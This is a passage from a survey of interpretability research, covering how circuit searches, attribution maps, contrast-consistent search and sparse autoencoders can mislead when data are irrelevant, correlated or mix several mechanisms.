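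Induction heads are often tested on a random sequence repeated exactly, but that test could not have shown the need for some of these changes. If each token occurs only once in the sequence, searching for the last token and searching for the last three find the same place. On a web page, the same word occurs in many contexts, so the two searches often find different places. Redwood ran its test only on web text, though, so its figures don't separate how much of the initial shortfall came from natural text and how much came from the strictness of the test.

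### One attention head across a whole training distribution

Researchers can also choose one component and try to explain everything it does, rather than explaining a single task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attempts this for L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work on narrow tasks had found "negative" heads of this kind, which lower the score of the correct answer, whether that is the right name in the indirect-object prompts or the right continuation of repeated random tokens. Such a head seems harmful when judged by either task alone.

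The function of head L10H7 becomes clear on ordinary text. Earlier layers often predict that a word from the context will appear again. Given "All's fair in love and", they predict "love". L10H7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression*. It explains the results on both narrow tasks, where copying happens to be correct, so suppressing it looks like a mistake.

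Some of their evidence comes directly from the weights, so it doesn't depend on a sample of text. They calculated what the head would do if it attended to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary in turn. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. A similar calculation found that for 95.7% of tokens, a prediction of that token would make the head attend to it more than to any other. These calculations assume simplified inputs, with only one token's information present at a time, and the researchers found that this does not fully match the head's attention on real text.

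They therefore also measured how much of the head's effect on OpenWebText copy suppression explains. At each position they kept the head's output only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with its average. To measure the damage they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The share explained is

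1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head averaged out)

where each D is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%, meaning that the restricted head caused 23.1% as much disturbance as removing the head's direct effect altogether. Among the 1% of cases where removing it mattered most, the share explained was 88.1%.

Other measures gave different results. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but that figure lets the head's helpful and harmful effects cancel out. When McDougall and colleagues counted every change in the loss regardless of direction, the figure fell to 45%. The 76.9% should also be compared with the scores of other heads, not with zero. The same restrictions preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as L10H7. The evidence supports copy suppression as the head's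 main role, but much of what the head does on ordinary text remains unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also say they cannot predict exactly when the head will suppress a word, or how strongly.

The finding extends at least partly to other models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that copy suppression heads appear at similar points in training across sizes. These heads could still have a different mix of roles in each model, and an explanation can become popular without anyone repeating the full accounting.

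### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

These results date from 2021 to 2024, and most of the models were small even then. A pessimist could conclude from them that studying a model on familiar inputs reveals little about its behaviour on new ones. That would be a serious problem, because developers most need explanations for situations they have not tested. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a scientific theory of AI should be judged largely by its predictions about unseen data. They also note that most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single point in its training.

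Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings made of one type of bracket. Half of the training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, such as "(())". The other half had unequal numbers, so they could not be properly nested. A model could classify all of these strings correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree only on strings such as "())(", which has two of each bracket but closes one before opening it. The training data contained no such strings.

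All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they behaved very differently on the new ones. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Many of the rest were in between.

The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the models processed familiar strings. Some attention heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected that many had such a head.

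Attention patterns were most useful for predicting the rule when the predictor had not seen a model's combination of training settings before. These settings were depth, width and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). When the test models shared their settings with models already studied, predictions from the settings scored 0.95 and predictions from attention patterns scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For unseen combinations, predictions from the settings fell to 0.54, while those from attention patterns still scored 0.73.

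Li and colleagues found a weaker version of the same result in 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. On familiar sentences, the models could use either of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary. Of the models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% used the main-clause rule on new sentences. That is only slightly higher than the share among all 79 models, which the published figures imply was about two-thirds.

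The same experiments show how familiar data can mislead. The most common type of nesting-related head attended to different positions depending on how a string ended. On new strings, a quarter of these heads switched to consistently attending to the positions they should have ignored. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns in models that had this type of head on new strings, the models followed the nesting rule more closely. The presence of these heads was a good sign that a model followed the rule, even though the heads worked against it. In models with heads that always attended to the misplaced brackets, disabling the patterns made the models follow the rule less closely.

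Disabling attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. A researcher testing only familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. They also found 18 single-layer models that judged new strings only by their first bracket. The models could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified many of them, so their accuracy on those strings did not reveal the problem.

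Circuit searches have a similar problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits on four tasks in pretrained language models. It scored each circuit's faithfulness and separately measured its performance on held-out inputs, using the same procedure for every candidate. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the worse held-out performance had the higher faithfulness score. One reason is that overwriting the rest of the network puts a circuit in conditions that the intact model may never produce, and some circuits happen to do well in them.

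Causal tests can still be useful for prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model has computed the intermediate values that the task requires, and another predicts correctness from those values. On new kinds of input, both did better than methods that ignored which features cause the model's behaviour.

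The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues predicted whether individual answers would be right, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole model would follow. Both methods require researchers to know what to look for. Li and colleagues designed the data around two candidate rules, and Huang and colleagues needed to identify the intermediate values that matter for each task. Researchers usually have neither a short list of candidate rules nor an agreed set of intermediate values for an open-ended request to a language model.

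## Irrelevant and correlated content in the input

A natural input usually contains much more than a network needs for its decision. A photograph of a dog also shows grass and sky, and a film review may mention the weather. Content is *irrelevant* to a decision if removing it would leave the network's output unchanged. Two pieces of content are *correlated* if they tend to vary together, as the brightness of the dog and the brightness of the grass do. Irrelevant and correlated content can both mislead an interpretability method even when researchers run it on the inputs they want to explain, so better coverage of inputs does not solve the problem.

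Nobody knows for certain what a network relied on in an ordinary photograph, so a strange attribution map could mean that the method made a mistake or that the network relied on something unexpected. Researchers have therefore built artificial inputs in which they know which parts matter.

### Gradients and the block without a digit

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made a dataset called BlockMNIST from handwritten digits. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which is the label. The other contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, which looks the same regardless of the label. The digit is on top in half of the images. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the crossed square left their predictions unchanged on almost every image.

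The researchers then computed the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to each pixel. In a multilayer perceptron and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the gradients were large on the crossed square as well as on the digit. Someone reading a map of these gradients would wrongly conclude that the network had used both.

Shah and colleagues call the cause *feature leakage*. Because the digit can appear in either block, the network has to be sensitive to both, and the gradient is large wherever a digit could have been. They tested this with a second dataset in which the digit is always on top, and the gradients highlighted the digit but not the square. This is unusually clean evidence about the effect of data, because the square was equally irrelevant in both datasets and only the variety of digit positions changed.

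A tiny model shows how leakage arises. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, and in each example one input is +1 or −1, depending on the label, while the other is 0. The gradient is always 1 for both inputs, even though the input that equals 0 adds nothing to the output. The gradient correctly predicts how the output would change if an input changed, but people tend to read an attribution map as showing what produced the output.

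A linear model like this one cannot do better, because its gradient is the same for every example. A multilayer perceptron could, but Shah and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to. In their simplified dataset, each example has d slightly noisy blocks, and the signal appears in exactly one of the first d/2. They showed that, among infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large on every block where the signal could appear and zero on the others. Other theoretical work suggests that training leads to maximum-margin classifiers. The theorem doesn't show that every trained network behaves this way, but a network with 10,000 hidden neurons did so on a version of the data with ten numbers per example.

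*Adversarial training*, which trains a network to resist small input changes chosen to cause mistakes, removed the leakage. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. A plausible reason is that such a network must learn to ignore faint marks in the block without a digit, but Shah and colleagues leave the explanation open.

They also looked for the problem in ordinary image datasets, where the relevant pixels are unknown. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the pixels with the smallest. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. When the gradients came from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or a ten-class version of ImageNet, the first network was less accurate whenever they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels. It was more accurate when the gradients came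 from multilayer perceptrons trained on photographs of house numbers, or from adversarially trained networks on any of the four datasets tested. Because the test trains new networks, it measures which pixels are informative about the label, and these may differ from the pixels the original network used.

### When several objects decide the answer

BlockMNIST networks rely on one object. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark that also covers decisions based on several objects. Its images are black squares with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers labelled the images using a rule they chose, trained a network on them, and checked its accuracy on every combination of objects to confirm that it had learned the rule.

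Two of the seven rules, such as "answer 1 if there is a large box", depend on one object. The other five depend on several. Under one of these, if the large box is present, the answer depends on whether the small box is there too. If the large box is absent, the answer depends on the letter.

Kim and colleagues measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success. For the one-object rules, most methods succeeded on average, though the plain gradient and three related methods did not. Adding an irrelevant object lowered the score of every method, even though the network still followed the same rule. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method that succeeded on every combination of objects under both rules.

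Every method's average score fell on the rules with several objects. The best methods barely reached one half, and with one exception, no method succeeded on all combinations under any of these rules. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, was among the best. Its maps still highlighted essentially every object in every image, so a user could not have used them to tell which rule the network followed.

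Part of this difficulty comes from the format of an attribution map. When the large box appears without the small box, the small box's absence helps decide the answer, but the map has no pixels on which to show that absence. The format does not explain all of the difficulty, because on images with a large box and the letter B, most methods put more weight on the letter, which the rule ignores in that case.

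Scores fell when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method's worst score was then far below one half, even for the one-object rules. Adversarial training improved the gradient maps for those rules, as it did on BlockMNIST, but scores still dropped when the rule depended on several objects.

Similar problems arise when the inputs are tables of numbers. Many methods explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, one for each feature. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested five of these methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. Each formula was a sum of known terms, such as x₁ + log(x₁x₄), so the researchers knew the correct contributions. When terms shared features, they added up the contributions of those features before comparing, so a method was not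 penalized for dividing credit differently within a term.

The errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of terms that combine features, and the number of features in each such term. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features, did best. On real data, Carmichael and Scheirer measured error on a scale where 0 means the contributions are in the right proportions and 1 means they are unrelated to the true ones. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on three tabular datasets and 0.049 on shrunken images of digits. The error of LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the errors to assumptions built into the methods, such as the assumption that features are independent. The models they tested were sums of separate parts, and ordinary neural networks usually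 contain more interactions.

### A useful feature that is unrelated to the label

Correlation can make a feature useful to a model even if the feature alone reveals nothing about the label. Suppose a model has to classify an object as light (y = +1) or dark (y = −1) under varying lighting. It receives the object's brightness, x₁ = y + n, and the background's brightness, x₂ = n. The lighting n is independent of y and is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

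The sign of x₁ gives the right answer only about 69% of the time, because the lighting often outweighs the object's own colour. Predicting from the background alone is no better than guessing. But x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so the best linear model gives the object a weight of 1 and the background a weight of −1. Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*, because the model uses it to cancel unwanted variation in another feature.

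An attribution method that reports the size of these weights gives the background as much importance as the object. The model uses the background, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 69% without it. The score is a mistake only if it is taken to mean that the background is evidence about the object's colour, which it is not. Similarly, a blood measurement can have a high attribution score without being a sign of the disease that a model predicts.

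*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label, and found that many popular methods do poorly by this standard. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived exact results for a problem with two features, one of them a suppressor, which is unrelated to the label but correlated with the other feature. Many methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score, while others gave it zero because they took the correlation between the features into account. Refining the gradient does not help, because gradient methods and several related ones return the weights when the model is linear, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out.

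One correction is to calculate each feature's covariance with the model's output. In the lighting example, the output equals y, so the covariance is 1 for the object and 0 for the background. This calculation requires data. The weights describe this simple model completely, but they would also be 1 and −1 if x₁ and x₂ were independent and both informative, so they can't be used to distinguish the two situations.

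### A limit on two popular methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can settle basic questions about a model, such as whether its output would rise or fall if one feature increased. Their theorem covers any method with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output over a set of baseline inputs:

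φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where φⱼ is the attribution of feature j and X is drawn from the baseline. The baseline might be the training data or a single reference input, such as a black image. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

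The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The second is that the possible models include ones that behave in any specified way within that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

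Under these assumptions, for any two ways the model might depend on the feature near x, no test that uses only the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing which one is true. The test's specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity, both measured on the least favourable model, and random guessing achieves the same trade-off.

For example, two models each take one feature, with x = 0 and a single baseline value of 1. Between −0.2 and 0.2, one model has slope 1 and the other has slope −1. Beyond 0.2, both outputs fall linearly to −5 at the baseline. Both models output 0 at x, so by completeness the attribution is 0 − (−5) = 5 in each case. The attribution depends on the distant baseline and cannot show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

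The theorem does not rule out every approach. These methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. Researchers can also run the model on many nearby inputs and measure how its output changes. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% response to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

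The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so a real trained network could be easier to explain. In tests of ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the gradient, did much better than guessing on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

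The theorem requires flexible models but does not assume that the data is rich. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on tabular data learn simpler functions, which would make their gradients more informative. That would fit the pattern in the other experiments, but they did not test the conjecture separately.

### Searching for truth without labels

Irrelevant content can also mislead methods that search a language model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. CCS needs no labelled examples, which makes it attractive for finding out what a model represents as true on questions people cannot answer themselves.

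CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, to remove the obvious difference between the two endings. Finally, it trains a probe that assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second, by minimising

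(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of the probabilities is close to 0, so minimizing it keeps the probe from answering 0.5 every time. The method relies on the assumption that few properties other than truth fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question fits the CCS objective. For example, let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the objective exactly zero. CCS may not find that probe, since the activations may not contain the property in a usable form. But the objective doesn't favor truth over other such properties, so the result depends on what is prominent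 in the activations.

The researchers tested this by adding a prominent but irrelevant feature to the input. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data all identified the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, a substantial number now identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

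Real datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of half their reviews, so the second experiment used a stated opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. An instruction-tuned version of another model showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer, rather than the opinion itself.

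A third experiment removed the stated opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given on new texts about companies, but remained accurate on other topics. The two other methods stayed accurate on both kinds of text.

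Ordinary choices of wording also affected results. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret the questions literally. Differences between prompts were less systematic for other models.

A probe trained on labelled examples worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about sentiment after the researchers added a distraction. The unsupervised methods failed because something else stood out more. Natural text has many properties that could stand out, including who is speaking and what they believe. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to ignore words like "Banana", but suspect that even these methods will fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of the people it is imitating. Their experiments provide some support for this, although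 the third, which is closest to a natural case, affected only one of the three methods.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

If a method gives sensible-looking results even for a network with random weights, its results may come from the data or the architecture and reveal little about what a trained network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues applied this control to attribution maps in 2018. Kim and colleagues report that only a few methods passed, including the plain gradient. According to Shah and colleagues, the methods that failed included Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Multiplying by the input can mislead because, if black pixels have the value 0, the product is 0 on every black pixel. For a white digit on a black background, the map can therefore only highlight the digit, whatever the weights are. People may find such a map convincing because it has the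 shape of the object, even though that shape comes from the image.

A method can pass the control and still highlight the wrong part of the input. The plain gradient, for example, changes when the weights change, but it still highlights the wrong block in BlockMNIST.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several randomised versions of each. They trained autoencoders on every version and picked 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model labelled each latent based on text that activated it, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples had activated the latent.

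In many settings, the labels for random networks worked about as well as those for trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. When every occurrence of a token in the trained model received a new random vector, scores fell close to chance. Much of what makes a latent easy to label therefore seems to be the regular structure of text, which random layers preserve.

Latents in random networks tended to be active on a single token or a few, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The standard scores don't capture this difference, because a label for a single-token latent, such as "the word *serendipitous*", is very easy to apply. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks and better measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not conclude that autoencoders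 find nothing real in trained models.

The confusion may be specific to certain kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that used autoencoders and found much more structure in transformers trained on chess than in randomly initialized ones. They suggest language is unusual because its rare items, such as uncommon words, already have a meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or visible in a single move.

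*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The proposed test applies an interpretability method to the trained network and to B randomised copies. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

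p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

Comparison with random networks changed the conclusions of three probing experiments. At every layer, probes on BERT's activations predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and random layers pass it on.

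In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The researchers randomised the later layers but kept the trained token vectors that enter them. Probes on these vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes after the last random layer still explained about 38%. Probes did better after the last trained layer than after the last random one, so the trained layers had added some geographical information, but comparing their result with guessing would have made that contribution look much larger.

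The choice of random network therefore determines what the test measures. Randomising the whole network measures the effect of all the training, while keeping the trained token vectors isolates what the later layers contribute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls even beating a random network a low bar, because it does not rule out other explanations.

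## Datasets on which a model uses several mechanisms

People usually call a set of prompts one task if they would solve them all the same way, but a language model may solve them in several ways. A *mixture of mechanisms* is a dataset on which a model uses different components for different inputs. A mixture can mislead a circuit search even if the search covers every kind of input and the prompts contain nothing irrelevant.

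The problem arises because most automatic searches average each connection's scores over the dataset. Suppose connection A has an effect of 1 on half of the prompts and no effect on the rest, while connection B has the opposite pattern. Each has an average effect of 0.5, the same as a connection with an effect of 0.5 on every prompt. The search keeps both A and B, so the circuit includes the connection that affects each prompt's output, and its faithfulness can be 1 on every prompt. A researcher who reads this circuit as a single algorithm will look for how A and B work together, even though the model never uses both on the same prompt.

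Testing A alone would reveal the split, because A would score 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half. But researchers have no reason to run that test unless they already suspect a mixture. Averaging can also hide a connection that matters on every prompt. If a connection raises the score of the right answer by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero and the search discards it.

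### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small has one of the longest records of testing of any circuit. In their account, some attention heads detect which name occurs twice, and others use this information to reduce attention to that name. Heads in later layers, called *name movers*, then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. The account does not depend on where the two people went or what one gave the other.

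uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the prompts on which this circuit differs most from the full model. They took 1,000 prompts such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". They took another 1,000 prompts with unrelated names to supply replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million possible pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

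The average divergence was 5.15, and the worst was 14.64. In the worst case, the full model strongly predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three predictions are "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name that occurs only in the replacement prompt. Many of the worst prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

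Their list of the ten worst pairs only modestly supports this idea. Six of the ten mention a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman and the names in the replacement prompt are men's, so the difference in gender may matter too.

The choice of replacement prompts strongly affects the result. Researchers originally tested the circuit with replacement prompts that kept the same place and object and changed only the names. With those prompts, the average divergence falls from 5.15 to 0.59, although the worst pair is still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. To justify their stricter test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published account gives the place and object no role. A circuit for another GPT-2 task, completing a range of years such as "from the year 1694 to 16", did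 much better under the stricter test. Its top prediction matched the full model's even on its ten worst pairs.

A search like this doesn't need many prompts. If researchers sort the divergences for 1,282 random prompts from lowest to highest, there is a 95% chance that the value 96% of the way up the list is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This guarantee covers only prompts from the same generator, which drew from just eight objects.

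### Separate circuits for separate prompts

A list of prompts on which a circuit fails shows that the circuit is incomplete, but not whether the model is doing something different on those prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt instead of averaging across prompts. They work backwards from the prediction and split the input to each attention head that matters into the contributions of earlier components along different directions. They then remove the largest contributions until the head no longer attends to the token it originally attended to. The removed contributions are the *signals* that caused the head to attend to that token.

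They applied this to indirect-object prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups that corresponded to the wording. The two models are similar in size but divided the same task differently, and a researcher could not have predicted either division from the task's definition.

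The groups in GPT-2 Small differ in the signals that one of the name movers receives. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to that mark. When the giver comes second, this mark would pick out the giver, and the name mover instead relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure. This may help explain why Miller and colleagues found the original circuit more faithful on prompts that name the giver first.

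The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping, because a language model wrote and judged them. In GPT-2 Small, only 63% of the signals had a description that fit the text that activated them significantly better than it fit random text. The figure was 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google.

Franco and colleagues also translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The similarity between two languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.88 with a measure of how closely the languages are related, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

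All of these results describe the structure of circuits. Franco and colleagues did not run one group's circuit on another group's prompts, so the results don't show how much the differences between circuits affect the model's answers.

### Tests of transfer

Rai and colleagues ran each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. They first built a dataset by mixing two tasks, addition and *entity binding* (matching things that a text pairs together, such as the objects and boxes in their prompts). They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, and kept the top 5% of connections in each search.

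| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other task's prompts, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. The search on the mixed dataset still returned one circuit that did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms in one circuit, as in the example with A and B, and the faithfulness scores did not reveal this. Other pairs of tasks, other models and two other search methods gave similar results.

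Addition and questions about boxes are easy to tell apart, so Rai and colleagues next looked for mixtures of mechanisms within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the test variant's own circuit by more than random variation could explain.

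Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The results depended on the task. All 9 pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, as did 3 of the 5 for addition. Of the 21 indirect-object pairs, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in only one and 4 in neither. Of the 101 entity-binding pairs, 28 transferred in both directions, 70 in only one and 3 in neither.

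The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Llama, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three, perhaps because adding three numbers uses the same mechanism plus something more. Any drop larger than random variation counted as a failure, so some failures may be small. Others were large, such as the fall from 0.93 to 0.27 between questions about the first and eighth objects in a list. The circuits for those two objects shared 41% of their combined connections, compared with 60–76% for neighbouring objects.

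### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose a remedy called *data-driven circuit discovery*, which sorts the prompts into groups and then runs an ordinary circuit search on each group. To form the groups, they record which connections account for 99% of the total attribution on each prompt, compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt, and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm. They don't tell the algorithm which task or variant a prompt came from.

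Grouping the prompts and finding circuits for each group worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In GPT-2 Small, this method split a dataset of indirect-object prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, each containing only one of the two tasks. Circuits from the sequence groups were highly faithful on sequences but scored near zero on almost all of the indirect-object prompts. The reverse was true of circuits from the indirect-object groups. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on all the prompts.

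The results were weaker within a single task. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, at least 87% of prompts landed in a group made up mostly of their own variant. But the circuits from these groups clearly specialized in different variants for only four of the seven pairs, and random groups showed a boundary for two. For the pairs that transferred in one or both directions, grouping was not consistently better than chance.

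Grouping is therefore most useful when the mechanisms differ greatly, which is also when a researcher is most likely to notice the differences without help. To group prompts within a task, Rai and colleagues had to set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic method made too many. A researcher with unlabelled text would not know the right number. Any errors in the attribution scores also affect the groups. The researcher still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common and how to assign new prompts to a group.

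### Three ways to find an item in a list

Grouping also assumes that each prompt relies on one main mechanism. Research on entity binding suggests that a model can use several at once. Earlier studies, mostly with two or three pairs, had concluded that language models find the answer by position. For example, if the cup is in the second name-object pair, a model asked who has the cup would identify that position and then retrieve the name from the same pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this conclusion with lists of up to 20 groups of entities.

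They designed patching experiments in which different mechanisms would give different answers. In an example of the same kind, the first prompt gives Ana a pen, Bo a cup, Cy a hat and Di a map, and asks what Di has. The second gives Bo the pen, Ana the hat, Cy the cup and Di the map, and asks what Ana has. The researchers copy the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. There are three possible results:

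- If the activations contain a position, the model will look in the second place and answer "cup".
- If they contain the name in the question, it will look up Ana and answer "pen". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the *lexical* mechanism.
- If they contain a pointer to the answer itself, it will find the hat and answer "hat". This is the *reflexive* mechanism.

The reflexive mechanism can answer questions that the lexical one cannot. A transformer reads from left to right, so when it processes "Ana" it has not yet seen "hat" and cannot store the hat with her name. To answer "Who has the hat?", it can instead store a pointer to "Ana" at the later word "hat". To confirm that the activations contained a pointer rather than the finished answer, the researchers used a second prompt whose answer did not appear in the first. Patching activations from the second prompt into the first just before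 retrieval did not make the model give the missing word, but patching one layer later did.

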